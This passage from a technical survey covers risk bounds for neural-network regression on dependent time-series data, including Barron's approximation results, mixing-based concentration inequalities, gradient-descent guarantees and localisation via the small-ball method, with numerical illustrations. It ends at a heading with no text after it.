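The width does not appear in the corollary because $C$ absorbs it. The proof of Proposition 3.1 multiplies $\gamma_2(\Theta)$ by $C_1^2$. If $A\ge1$ and the scale of the target is no larger than that of the predictions, the separate bounds give $C_1$ of order $KLA^2c_X$. The coefficient of $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ is then of order

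$$K^3L^2A^5c_X^2 .$$

Doubling the width multiplies the leading term by 8, and doubling the bound on the weights multiplies it by 32. The coefficient of $d\log n/n$ grows faster with the width, like $K^{7/2}$. Using the smaller constant $\sqrt{2K}$ in the increment condition would reduce the powers in the leading term to $K^{5/2}$ and $A^4$. Both forms of the result are for a fixed width, so if $K$ grows with $T$, the bound has to include these powers explicitly.

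The table below lists the three terms inside the brackets for $d=10$, $K=5$ and $T=10{,}000$. Its first row is the limit of very fast decay, in which $n=T$.

| Decay of $\beta(l)$ | $n$ | $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ | $d\log n/n$ | $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent data | 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 99.9% |
| $l^{-22}$ | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.069 | 0.048 | 98.7% |
| $l^{-10}$ | 100 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 87% |

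With $n=100$ there are 55 parameters for 100 effective observations. Replacing $d$ with $p$ raises the first two entries of the last row to 1.6 and 2.5.

The constant $C$ is large. For ReLU units with $A=1$, independent standard normal inputs and a standard normal target, a single network has scale at most $5\times1.63=8.2$. The coefficient of $\gamma_2(\Theta)\sqrt{\log T/n}$ in the proof exceeds $256\times8.2^2$, or about 17,000, and $\gamma_2(\Theta)$ is at least the radius of the parameter set, $\sqrt{10}$. For $n=100$, the first term of the bound is therefore more than 16,000, although no network in this class has an excess risk above 21. With $\zeta=10$, the first term would not fall below 1 until $T$ reached about $2\times10^{22}$.

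### Estimation, approximation and optimisation

Like any oracle inequality, the corollary bounds only the estimation error, and it does so for the exact minimiser of the empirical risk. A practical training algorithm returns some other parameter $\tilde\theta$. If $\tilde\theta$ lies in $\Theta$, the risk of its network exceeds the risk of the regression function by

$$R(\tilde\theta)-R(f^*)\le\underbrace{\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}R(\theta)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{2\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}|R_T(\theta)-R(\theta)|}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R_T(\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta\in\Theta}R_T(\theta)}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

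The proof is the same as for the basic inequality, except that the middle bracket can now be positive. This bracket is the optimisation error, the amount by which the trained network's training loss exceeds the lowest attainable value. More data reduce the estimation error, but with $K$ fixed they need not reduce either of the other two errors.

The optimisation error can persist however long the series is. For example, let $Y=\max(0,X)$ with a standard normal $X$, and fit one ReLU unit, $\psi\max(0,wx)$, by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The choice $\psi=w=1$ fits perfectly. But if $w$ starts below zero, the unit is active only for negative inputs, where the target is 0. With sufficiently small steps, training shrinks the unit's output towards zero and $w$ never becomes positive, so the risk ends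 at 1/2.

In this example the forecaster can see the failure, because the training loss also ends near 1/2. Uniform concentration makes such information useful. It holds for every network in $\Theta$ at once, so it also covers whichever one the algorithm returns, and

$$R(\tilde\theta)\le R_T(\tilde\theta)+\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}|R_T(\theta)-R(\theta)|$$

requires no theory of the algorithm. The weights only have to stay within their bounds, which one can enforce by projecting them back after each step. What the forecaster loses is the comparison with the best network in the class, since that requires knowing the lowest attainable training loss.

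Finding that minimum is hard in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites Blum and Rivest's result that training is NP-complete even for two hidden units with step activations. It also cites a proof that training a network with one hidden layer is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Froese and Hertrich prove in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that empirical risk minimisation for one hidden layer of ReLU units stays NP-hard when the number of inputs is fixed.

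The width can still grow in that last result. If both $d$ and $K$ are fixed, an exhaustive search takes polynomial time. Each ReLU unit divides the observations into active and inactive cases, and once we fix these divisions and the signs of the output weights, the remaining least squares problem is convex. The search is still impractical because there are so many divisions. A hyperplane through the origin can split 10,000 points in ten dimensions in about $5\times10^{30}$ ways, so five units have more than $10^{150}$ combinations.

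### What is known about gradient training

Amorino and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners train networks by gradient descent, using back-propagation to compute the gradients, and offer their result as a benchmark. A theorem about the trained network itself has to control all three errors together.

Braun and colleagues analyse gradient descent for networks with one hidden layer and independent data in *Convergence rates for shallow neural networks learned by gradient descent* (2021). With the hidden weights held fixed, the squared loss is a convex function of the output weights. Their proof discards the gradient with respect to the hidden weights and shows that each step still closes at least a certain fraction of the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss attainable by changing the output weights alone. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient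 descent with pruning* (2026) gives the resulting rate as $T^{-1/2}$ up to a logarithmic factor. This rate holds for logistic units with a suitable random start, provided that the Fourier transform of the regression function decays fast enough.

The closest result for dependent data comes from Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*. They assume geometric $\beta$-mixing, a sub-Gaussian target, bounded inputs and a regression function of smoothness $\nu$, where $\nu=1$ means that it is Lipschitz. For any $\epsilon>0$, their trained network satisfies

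$$\mathbb E\,\bigl(f_{\tilde\theta}(X)-f^*(X)\bigr)^2\le C_\epsilon\,T^{-\frac{2\nu}{2\nu+d}+\epsilon}.$$

Apart from $\epsilon$, this is the best possible rate for independent data. The left-hand side is the distance to the regression function itself, so the bound includes the approximation and optimisation errors. If the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension $d^*$, $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. The bound assumes that the inputs are bounded, so it does not cover the Gaussian autoregression when the inputs are its own past values.

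The trained network consists of many small subnetworks side by side, with random inner weights and with output weights that start at zero. Kohler and colleagues approximate the network by a function that is linear in its parameters, for which the squared loss is convex. They show that gradient descent then reaches nearly as low a training loss as any fixed parameter vector $\theta^*$, up to a term proportional to $\|\theta^*-\theta_{\text{start}}\|^2$. To keep this term small, a good $\theta^*$ must lie close to the starting point. With enough subnetworks, some will by chance have nearly the right inner weights. Spreading the required output weight over $N$ of these subnetworks makes both the individual output weights and the squared distance of order $1/N$.

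This argument requires an enormous width. For ten inputs and $\nu=1$, the theorem requires five hidden layers and subnetworks with about 710,000 inner weights each, and the number of subnetworks must grow faster than $T$ to the power of three million. That number is polynomial in $T$, but no computer could store the network. The theorem uses one hidden layer only for a single input and $\nu\le1$, and with $\nu=1$ the number of units must then grow faster than $T^{106}$. The theorem shows that geometric mixing does not change the exponent of the rate, but its networks have almost nothing in common with a network of five units.

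Several groups have proved that gradient descent reaches the global minimum when the network is very wide, but Kohler and colleagues point to an earlier result of Kohler and Krzyżak showing that such networks can generalise poorly. In the inequality above, the optimisation error is then zero, but the bound on the estimation error may be useless.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) supplies part of what a guarantee for small trained networks would need. It proves that the training loss converges without assuming independent inputs, but requires the $T$ input vectors to have a joint density. This condition fails when a forecaster uses two or more lags of the series, because consecutive input vectors then share values. The theorem also does not cover the risk on new data.

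Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer trained on independent data. They compare the finite network with an idealised one that has infinitely many units and unlimited data. If the idealised network's excess risk falls faster than $t^{-2}$ in training time $t$, after at most a short initial phase, then under regularity conditions the finite network can reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ with numbers of units, observations and gradient steps that are polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. Many smooth targets meet this speed condition in their simulations, but they do not prove that it holds in general. As of November 2026, they describe finite-sample guarantees for gradient training of such networks as largely open, even for independent data.

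*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) reports a 2020 theorem of Xu and Gu on Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that trains a network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. For data from a Markov decision process, the method converges at rate $1/\sqrt T$ if the network is sufficiently wide. This guarantee also does not cover networks of a small fixed width.

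The theory is more complete for models that are linear in their parameters. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) proves one-step prediction guarantees for least squares estimators of such models from a single path, and leaves neural networks to future work because the theory does not carry over directly. *Gradient Descent Algorithm in Hilbert Spaces under Stationary Markov Chains* (2025) and *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) bound the error of gradient methods for quadratic losses on mixing Markov chains. Their results for geometric $\phi$-mixing do not cover the Gaussian autoregression, for which $\phi(l) = 1$ at every lag $l$.

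A forecaster can apply linear theory to a network by drawing the hidden weights at random and fitting only the output weights. The fit is then an ordinary least squares problem with $K$ coefficients, so there is no optimisation error. However, the approximation error depends on the random draw and may be large with only five units.

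## Networks whose width grows with the sample

If the number of hidden units is fixed, the approximation error does not shrink as the series gets longer. Suppose a single input is uniform on $[0,1]$, the regression function is $f^*(x)=x$, and each hidden unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A network of $K$ such units plus a constant is a step function with at most $K+1$ pieces, so its mean squared distance from $f^*$ is at least $1/(12(K+1)^2)$. For $K=5$ this lower bound is about 0.0023.

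The width has to grow with $T$ for the network to approach $f^*$. But each new unit adds parameters, which raises the estimation error. The best width therefore depends on how fast additional units reduce the approximation error.

### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, answered this for functions that do not oscillate too much. Write $f$ as a superposition of waves, $f(x)=\int e^{i\omega'x}\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega$, and let

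$$C_f=\int\|\omega\|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

This number is large if $f$ contains strong high-frequency waves. A sigmoidal activation is a bounded function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right, such as the logistic function. If $C_f$ is finite, then for every $K$ and every distribution $\mu$ of the inputs on a ball of radius $r$, some network $f_K$ with $K$ sigmoidal units, intercepts and an output constant satisfies

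$$\int\bigl(f-f_K\bigr)^2d\mu\le\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{K}.$$

The exponent of $K$ does not depend on the number of inputs $d$. For every $K$, the output weights of $f_K$ can be chosen so that their absolute values sum to at most $2rC_f$.

The proof represents $f(x)-f(0)$ as an average of single units with output weights of size at most $2rC_f$, or as a limit of such averages. If $K$ of these units are drawn independently at random, their mean has expected squared error at most $(2rC_f)^2/K$, just as the variance of a mean of $K$ independent observations falls as $1/K$. At least one draw must therefore have squared error within this bound. This proves that a good network exists but doesn't show how to find it. Barron cites a lemma of Lee Jones showing that the error still falls at rate $1/K$ when the units are added and optimised one at a time, but he leaves open whether any algorithm can do this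 in time polynomial in $d$.

The advantage comes from adapting the hidden weights to $f$. If one chooses any $K$ basis functions in advance and fits only their coefficients, the worst squared error over all functions with $C_f\le C$ is at least of order $K^{-2/d}$. With ten inputs, reducing this error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many basis functions, while reducing Barron's bound tenfold takes only ten times as many hidden units. The lower limit also applies to networks with hidden weights drawn at random, independently of the data.

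The bound can still depend on the dimension $d$ through $C_f$. For the bell-shaped function $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$ of ten inputs, $C_f$ is the mean length of a standard normal vector, or 3.08, and the bound on the unit ball is $38/K$. The function stays between 0.61 and 1 on this ball, so approximating it by the constant 0.80 gives a squared error below 0.039. Barron's bound is smaller than this only when the network has at least about 980 units. For many radial functions and many products of one-dimensional functions, $C_f$ grows exponentially with $d$.

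The class also shrinks as $d$ grows, in the sense that stricter smoothness conditions are needed to guarantee membership. Barron's sufficient condition is that all partial derivatives up to some order above $1+d/2$ are square-integrable, which for ten inputs means derivatives up to at least order seven.

### The best width for independent data

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, combined this result with a bound on the estimation error. For independent data, the expected squared distance between the estimated network and $f^*$ is at most a constant times

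$$\frac{C_f^2}{K}+\frac{Kd}{T}\log T .$$

The second term is roughly the number of parameters divided by the sample size, with a logarithm. The basic inequality with a uniform bound would give the square root of this ratio, but the squared loss allows the faster rate. The two terms are equal when

$$K=C_f\sqrt{\frac{T}{d\log T}},$$

and their sum is then $2C_f\sqrt{d\log T/T}$. For $C_f=1$ and ten inputs, the best width is about 10 for 10,000 observations and 85 for a million. The sum falls from 0.19 to 0.024.

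Barron assumes that the inputs lie in a cube, the activation is Lipschitz, and the target lies in a known interval of length $b$. He clips the predictions to that interval. The forecaster can choose the width without knowing $C_f$ by restricting the parameters to a grid and minimising the empirical risk plus a penalty. The penalty is $\lambda/T$ times a complexity, which is essentially the logarithm of the number of grid points at that width. The risk bound is then a constant times the smallest achievable sum of approximation error and penalty. The constant is 7 for $\lambda=2b^2$ and 2.5 for $\lambda=3b^2$.

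Letting $K$ grow in the fixed-width corollary of Amorino and colleagues gives a far slower rate. With the bound on the weights held constant, the leading term contains a factor of $K^3$, and balancing $K^3\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ against $1/K$ gives an error of order $(d\log n/n)^{1/8}$. The rate is slower still for sigmoidal units, because Barron's approximation needs hidden weights that increase with $K$.

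### From independent data to time series

Modha and Masry (1996), in *Minimum complexity regression estimation with weakly dependent observations*, extended Barron's penalised estimator to strongly mixing ($\alpha$-mixing) series and to series in which observations more than $m$ steps apart are independent. To do this, they proved a Bernstein inequality for mixing data, which Zou and colleagues later used. If $\alpha(l)\le A\exp(-c\,l^{b})$, the inequality's effective sample size $n$ is of order $T^{b/(b+1)}$.

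Putting $n$ in place of $T$ in Barron's bound gives a squared error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\approx T^{-\frac{b}{2(b+1)}},$$

where the approximation leaves out the logarithm. For $b=1$ this is $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for independent data. At realistic sample sizes the loss is severe. For ten inputs, $C_f=1$ and decay at the rate $0.9^l$, the formula for the best width, with $n$ in place of $T$, gives less than one hidden unit for 10,000 observations and between one and two for a million.

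Chen and White (1999), in *Improved rates and asymptotic normality for nonparametric neural network estimators*, avoided this loss for stationary series that are $\beta$-mixing or $\phi$-mixing. They also improved the approximation rate. For sufficiently smooth targets, the squared approximation error falls like

$$K^{-1-2a/(d+1)},$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the smoothness of the activation. Barron reports that no sigmoidal network can do better than $K^{-1-2/d}$ in the worst case over his class, so for large $d$ there is little left to gain. Balancing the new rate against $K\log T/T$ gives a squared error of order

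$$\Bigl(\frac{T}{\log T}\Bigr)^{-\frac{1+2a/(d+1)}{2(1+a/(d+1))}} .$$

As $a$ approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0.67 for one input, 0.60 for three and 0.54 for ten.

This small improvement over 1/2 matters for statistical inference. Economists often insert an estimated regression function into a formula for another quantity, such as an average derivative. In many of these formulas, the function's squared error appears as a remainder. For the final estimate to be asymptotically normal with errors of order $1/\sqrt T$, this remainder must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. Chen and White's rate meets this requirement, which Barron's just misses.

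Neither result covers the coin autoregression, which is not mixing. *An exponential inequality under weak dependence* (Kallabis and Neumann, 2006) replaces mixing with a covariance condition of the same kind as psi-weak dependence. The covariances must decay exponentially, and all moments of the series must be finite. The estimator is a network with one hidden layer and sine and cosine activations. Its squared error is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ in probability, which is Barron's rate for independent data.

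The estimator is hardly practical. Its hidden weights lie on a fixed grid of about $T^{d/2}$ frequencies. Ten inputs and 10,000 observations would require about $10^{20}$ basis functions. The rate does not contradict the lower limit for fixed bases, because the estimator uses so many functions. The penalty contains an arbitrary function that grows without limit, so the forecaster need not know the constants that describe the dependence. Kallabis and Neumann concede that this makes the result purely asymptotic.

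All these forecasting methods fix the number of lags in advance. In *Memory-universal prediction of stationary random processes*, Modha and Masry (1998) let the number of lags grow with the model. They aim for the best forecast given the infinite past of a strongly mixing series.

### Weight norms in place of parameter counts

Kallabis and Neumann can use so many basis functions because their penalty depends on the size of the coefficients and not on their number. The same idea removes the width from the estimation error of ordinary networks. Suppose that the absolute output weights add up to at most $V$. For any signs $\xi_i$,

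$$\sup_{f}\Bigl|\sum_i\xi_i f(X_i)\Bigr|=V\,\sup_{w}\Bigl|\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma(w'X_i)\Bigr| ,$$

because the sum is largest when the entire weight $V$ goes to the unit that fits the signs best. The Rademacher complexity of the class is therefore $V$ times that of a single unit, for every $K$.

A logistic unit is a mixture of threshold functions, which equal 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. Its complexity on $n$ independent observations is therefore of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, however large its hidden weights are. Since Barron's networks satisfy $V=2rC_f$ at any width, the estimation error for bounded targets is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for fixed $C_f$ and $r$. The forecaster can choose $K$ large enough to make the approximation error negligible. This recovers Barron's exponent of 1/2 without limiting the width or relying on the faster rate for squared loss. The blocking bound of Mohri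 and Rostamizadeh extends the result to geometrically $\beta$-mixing series, up to logarithms.

For classification with several layers, *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* gives a bound of this type for Markov chains. The activations take values between $-1$ and 1 and have Lipschitz constant $L_j$ in layer $j$. The absolute weights entering each unit of that layer add up to at most $b_j$. For a chosen margin $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the bound counts a training example as an error unless the network's output favours the correct label by more than $\delta$. To this training error it adds a complexity term,

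$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta}\,\prod_j(2L_jb_j+1)\;G_T ,$$

and some terms of order $1/\sqrt T$ that contain the mixing time and the spectral gap of the chain. The number $G_T$ measures how well the best single input fits Gaussian noise.

The bound depends on the network's depth but not on its width. With $L_j=b_j=1$, each layer multiplies the complexity by 3, which gives a factor of 9 for one hidden layer and an output unit, and 59,049 for ten layers. For ten inputs between $-1$ and 1, $G_T$ is at most about 0.024 at $T=10{,}000$. With one hidden layer and a margin of 0.5, the complexity term is then about 2.2, so the bound is uninformative, because an error probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take nearly five million observations.

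A more serious problem is that the complexity term uses the full $T$ as if the observations were independent. The proof relies on a symmetrisation inequality for chains that start in their stationary distribution and functions between $-1$ and 1. It bounds the expected largest gap by twice the complexity of the Markov data plus $\sqrt{2/(gT)}$, where $g$ is the spectral gap.

The inequality fails in the following example. Let a chain keep its value with probability 0.99 and otherwise draw a new uniform number from $[0,1]$, so that $g=0.01$. Let the class contain the indicator function of every finite set. The indicator of the observed values has average 1 on the sample and expectation 0, so the largest difference between average and expectation is always 1. For $T=10{,}000$, the inequality bounds this difference by about 0.22. The bound is too small because the random signs in the complexity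 partly cancel when a value occurs a hundred times in a row. Blocking avoids this error by computing the complexity on $n$ independent observations.

### What depth adds

One hidden layer can be inefficient for radial functions. Let $f^*(x)=h(\|x\|^2)$ for ten inputs, where $h$ is twice differentiable. For many such functions, $C_f$ is exponentially large in $d$. A deeper network can compute the ten squares, add them, and then apply $h$, so it only has to approximate functions of one variable. Barron suggested in 1994 that more elaborate networks might handle such cases.

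The general theory considers compositions $f^*=g_q\circ\dots\circ g_0$. Each component of $g_i$ depends on at most $t_i$ variables and has smoothness $\nu_i$. If every $\nu_i$ is at least 1, the benchmark rate for the squared error is

$$\varphi_T=\max_i\,T^{-\frac{2\nu_i}{2\nu_i+t_i}} .$$

The component that is hardest to estimate determines the rate. In the radial example this is $h$, which has one variable and smoothness 2, so the rate is $T^{-4/5}$. For a general twice differentiable function of ten variables, the rate is only $T^{-2/7}$.

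In *Theoretical analysis of deep neural networks for temporally dependent observations* (2022), Ma and Safikhani extended this rate to inputs that are $\alpha$-mixing with exponential decay. The noise must be sub-exponential and independent of the current and past inputs, but it may influence future inputs, as in an autoregression. The network uses ReLU units, its depth grows like $\log T$, and it has only about $T\varphi_T\log T$ nonzero parameters. If training comes close enough to the lowest empirical risk, the squared error is at most a constant times $\varphi_T(\log T)^7$. For independent data, the corresponding power of the logarithm is 3.

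In the radial example, with the unknown constants set to one, $T^{-4/5}(\log T)^3$ falls below 1 at about 2,000 observations. The four additional logarithmic factors in $T^{-4/5}(\log T)^7$ raise that threshold to about 7.5 trillion.

Ma and Safikhani also show that if the expected gap between the training loss and its minimum exceeds the statistical error, the risk has upper and lower bounds of the same order as this gap. Kohler and colleagues note that, for composite functions, nobody knows whether gradient descent can achieve the rate without a network or number of steps that grows exponentially with the sample size, even when the data are independent.

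One example in Ma and Safikhani's 2022 paper, nonlinear autoregressions whose noise has a positive density on the whole real line, does not satisfy the assumptions of its theorem. Such series are unbounded, but the paper's class of composite functions requires inputs in a bounded box.

A second theorem assumes a bounded series and covers linear autoregressions with infinitely many lags. The forecaster gives the network only the last $d$ values. If the coefficients $c_i$ satisfy $\sum_i(1+i)^a|c_i|<\infty$, choosing $d\approx T^{1/(a+1)}$ leads to a squared error of order $T^{-a/(a+1)}(\log T)^5$. For $a=1$ and 10,000 observations, $d$ is about 100. This rate seems improvable, because dropping the older lags changes the forecast by at most a constant times $d^{-a}$. The squared error from this step is therefore of order $d^{-2a}$, but the theorem uses $d^{-a}$. Balancing $d^{-2a}$ against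 $d/T$ suggests a rate of $T^{-2a/(2a+1)}$, which for $a=1$ is $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$.

### One inequality for many kinds of dependence

Each of these results starts from its own concentration inequality. Hang, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes*, proposed a common form. For a function with mean zero, variance at most $v^2$ and absolute value at most $B$, the probability that its average over the series exceeds $\varepsilon$ should be at most

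$$C\exp\Bigl(-\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{c_1v^2+c_2\varepsilon B}\Bigr).$$

Dependence enters only through $n$. Hang and colleagues applied the inequality to empirical risk minimisation and support vector machines, and obtained the same rates as for independent data, but with $n$ in place of $T$.

Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, did the same for deep networks. For a target of smoothness $\nu$ on a bounded set of inputs, their bound on the expected excess risk is of order

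$$n^{-\frac{\kappa\nu}{\kappa\nu+d}}(\log n)^3 .$$

The number $\kappa$ describes how the excess risk grows as a predictor moves away from the best one. It is 2 for the logistic loss in classification, and for the Huber loss if the noise is symmetric. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. For a general Lipschitz loss, $\kappa$ is 1, which gives a slower rate. The theorem requires a Lipschitz loss, so it does not cover the squared loss.

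The table shows $n$ up to constants, and the exponent of $1/T$ in the bound for $\kappa=2$, $\nu=2$ and four inputs.

| Dependence | $n$ | $n$ for $T=10{,}000$ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or $\phi$-mixing | $T$ | 10,000 | 1/2 |
| $\alpha$-mixing, exponential decay | $T/(\log T)^2$ | 118 | 1/2 |
| $\alpha$-mixing, decay like $e^{-c\sqrt l}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | 22 | 1/6 |
| $\mathcal C$-mixing, exponential decay | $T/(\log T)^2$ | 118 | 1/2 |
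| $\mathcal C$-mixing, decay like $l^{-5}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 | 1/4 |

For exponential $\alpha$-mixing, ignoring constants, the new $n$ is hardly larger at 10,000 observations than the $\sqrt T=100$ in Modha and Masry's inequality. At a million observations, $n$ is 5,200 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. For composite functions, Kengne and Wade's bound contains $(\log T)^5$ where Ma and Safikhani's contains $(\log T)^7$. In the radial example, the smaller power lowers the threshold from 7.5 trillion observations to about 73 million.

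The rates with exponent 1/2 in the table are optimal up to logarithms. Independent data satisfy every mixing condition, so no method can have a better worst-case rate over all mixing series than the best possible for independent data. This argument does not apply to autoregressions, where the inputs are past values of the series and cannot be independent of one another. Kengne and Wade report that earlier work on $\beta$-mixing series proved separate lower bounds for composite functions in this setting, and that a sparse-penalised network attains them up to logarithms.

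For the slower decays in the table, the upper bounds are worse than the lower bounds for independent data. The difference may come from the proofs or from the dependence itself.

In *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle*, Kengne and Wade (2026) fit the whole distribution of the errors instead of limiting large errors through the loss. They choose the network whose forecast errors have the smallest entropy, meaning the most concentrated distribution. For strongly mixing data with Gaussian noise, their rates again match the lower bounds up to a logarithmic factor. The method is mainly attractive in practice for non-Gaussian noise, where the variance describes the errors poorly.

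### Simulations and an inflation forecast

Ma and Safikhani compared dependent and independent data in a simulation with the target

$$Y_t=2\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos(X_{t,i})+\text{noise}.$$

Ma and Safikhani fitted a small ReLU network with 20 units in each hidden layer to samples of 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 observations, with 200 repetitions. They used half of each sample for training, a quarter for deciding when to stop training, and a quarter for testing. The errors were similar for dependent inputs and for independent inputs with the same distribution. They infer that the additional logarithms may be an artefact of the proof.

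The design is a weak test of that idea. The inputs follow

$$X_{t,i}=\rho X_{t-1,i+1}+\epsilon_{t,i}\quad(i=1,2,3),\qquad X_{t,4}=\epsilon_{t,4},$$

with $\rho=0.2$ or 0.6. Each coordinate on its own is therefore a series of independent values. Dependence exists only between different coordinates at different times, and input vectors four or more steps apart are exactly independent. A series with long memory might give a different result.

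In a second simulation, least squares regression learned faster on two linear autoregressions, while the network did better on two nonlinear ones, $X_t=0.5\sqrt{|X_{t-1}|}+\epsilon_t$ and $X_t=0.5\,|X_{t-1}|+\epsilon_t$.

They also forecast monthly US inflation from February 2002, using a rolling window of 453 months. The predictors were four lags of inflation and a selection from 524 other macroeconomic variables and their lags. The table gives the mean squared forecast errors. The networks had 100 units per hidden layer, and their results are averages over ten runs.

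| Share of other predictors included | One hidden layer | Four hidden layers | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.71 | 17.44 | 18.05 |
| 5% | 15.65 | 18.37 | 17.05 |
| 7.5% | 16.40 | 19.67 | 15.42 |
| 10% | 16.51 | 20.70 | 172.49 |

The network with one hidden layer had a lower error than the deeper one in every row of the table, but linear regression with 7.5% of the predictors had the lowest error overall. The regression's collapse at 10% is weak evidence for networks, because the networks had a weight penalty, dropout and early stopping, while the regression had no regularisation. A penalised linear regression would have been a fairer comparison.

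## When the squared loss gives faster rates and dependence costs less

For a network with ten inputs and five hidden units, trained on a million independent observations, Barron's estimation error $Kd\log T/T$ is 0.0007. The leading term in the fixed-width corollary of Amorino and colleagues, $\sqrt{d\log T/T}$, is 0.012. This term has a square root because the corollary bounds the ERM's error by the worst error in the class.

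The autoregression $U_t=0.9\,U_{t-1}+W_t$ shows how loose this approach can be. With the predictors $f_\theta(x)=\theta x$, $|\theta|\le1$, and 10,000 observations, the empirical risk at $\theta=-1$ typically differs from the true risk by about 0.9, so no bound on the largest gap between the two can be much smaller than that. Yet the excess risk of the ERM averages only about 0.0001. The risk at $\theta=-1$ exceeds the lowest risk by 19, about twenty times the typical error there, so the ERM practically never chooses such a predictor and the error does not matter. Localisation restricts the analysis to predictors near the best one.

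### Splitting the error in two

Let $f_{\theta_0}$ be the best predictor in the class, $e_t=Y_t-f_{\theta_0}(X_t)$ its forecast error, and $h=f_\theta-f_{\theta_0}$ the difference between another predictor and the best one. Write $\|h\|^2=\mathbb E\,h(X)^2$. Expanding the squares gives

$$R_T(\theta)-R_T(\theta_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(X_t)^2-\frac2T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,h(X_t).$$

For the ERM, the left-hand side cannot be positive, so the quadratic part is no larger than the noise part. Suppose that, for every $h$ in the class, the quadratic part is at least $c\|h\|^2$ and the noise part is at most $\nu\|h\|$. Then the ERM satisfies $c\|h\|^2\le\nu\|h\|$, so $\|h\|^2\le\nu^2/c^2$. With $p$ parameters, $\nu$ is typically of order $\sqrt{p/T}$, so the squared distance $\|h\|^2$ is of order $p/T$. If the class is linear or contains the regression function, this squared distance equals the excess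 risk.

The gain comes from the factor $\|h\|$ in the noise part. Suppose the constants are one, $p=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, so that $\sqrt{p/T}=0.032$. If we know only that $\|h\|\le1$, we get $\|h\|^2\le0.032$. This implies $\|h\|\le0.18$, and putting that bound back into the noise part gives $\|h\|^2\le0.0056$. The next round gives 0.0024, and the bounds on $\|h\|^2$ converge to $p/T=0.001$. The corresponding distance, $\|h\|=0.032$, is the critical radius.

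### A lower bound is enough for the quadratic part

The noise part needs an upper bound, but the quadratic part needs only a lower one. An unusually large $h(X_t)^2$ makes a bad predictor look even worse, which helps the ERM. Shahar Mendelson's small-ball method uses this asymmetry. It assumes that there are positive constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ with

$$\mathbb P\bigl(|h(X)|\ge\kappa_1\|h\|\bigr)\ge\kappa_2\quad\text{for every }h .$$

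Whenever this event occurs, $h(X_t)^2$ is at least $\kappa_1^2\|h\|^2$. If it occurs in at least a fraction $\kappa_2/2$ of the sample, the quadratic part is at least $\tfrac12\kappa_1^2\kappa_2\|h\|^2$. That fraction is an average of zeros and ones, so heavy tails in $X$ do not prevent it from concentrating around its mean. For linear predictors with Gaussian inputs, $|h(X)|$ exceeds its root mean square with probability 0.317, so we can take $\kappa_1=1$ and $\kappa_2=0.317$.

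The assumption fails when two predictors differ only on rare inputs. For example, the ReLU unit $\max(0,x-3)$ is zero for 99.9% of standard normal inputs. We can choose weights that make the threshold arbitrarily large, so no single positive $\kappa_2$ works for all ReLU networks with intercepts.

Brownlees and Guðmundsson apply the small-ball method to linear regression with $p$ coefficients. They assume geometric $\alpha$-mixing, slightly more than two moments, and inputs whose standardised distribution is dominated by a spherical one with a density. The excess risk of least squares is then at most a constant times

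$$\frac{p\log T}{T}$$

for sufficiently large $T$, with a failure probability of order $1/\log T$. The linear model need not be correct. No method can improve on $p/T$ even with independent data, so in this setting dependence costs at most a logarithm and a larger constant.

The noise part is easy to bound when $h$ is linear. If $h(x)=v'x$, the noise part is $2v'$ times the vector $\frac1T\sum_te_tX_t$. Each of the vector's $p$ coordinates is of order at most $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, so its length is of order at most $\sqrt{p\log T/T}$.

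The number of coefficients $p$ may grow with the sample size $T$, but dependence and heavy tails limit how fast. If $\alpha(l)\le e^{-cl}$ and the data have at least three moments, $p$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. For stationary data, the theorem also allows perfectly correlated inputs.

The constant is at least $(48/(\kappa_1^2\kappa_2))^2$, which is about 21,000 for Gaussian inputs with the best choice of $\kappa_1$. With ten coefficients and 10,000 observations, the bound exceeds 190, so at this sample size the theorem gives a rate but no useful bound on the risk.

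### Heavy tails beyond linear regression

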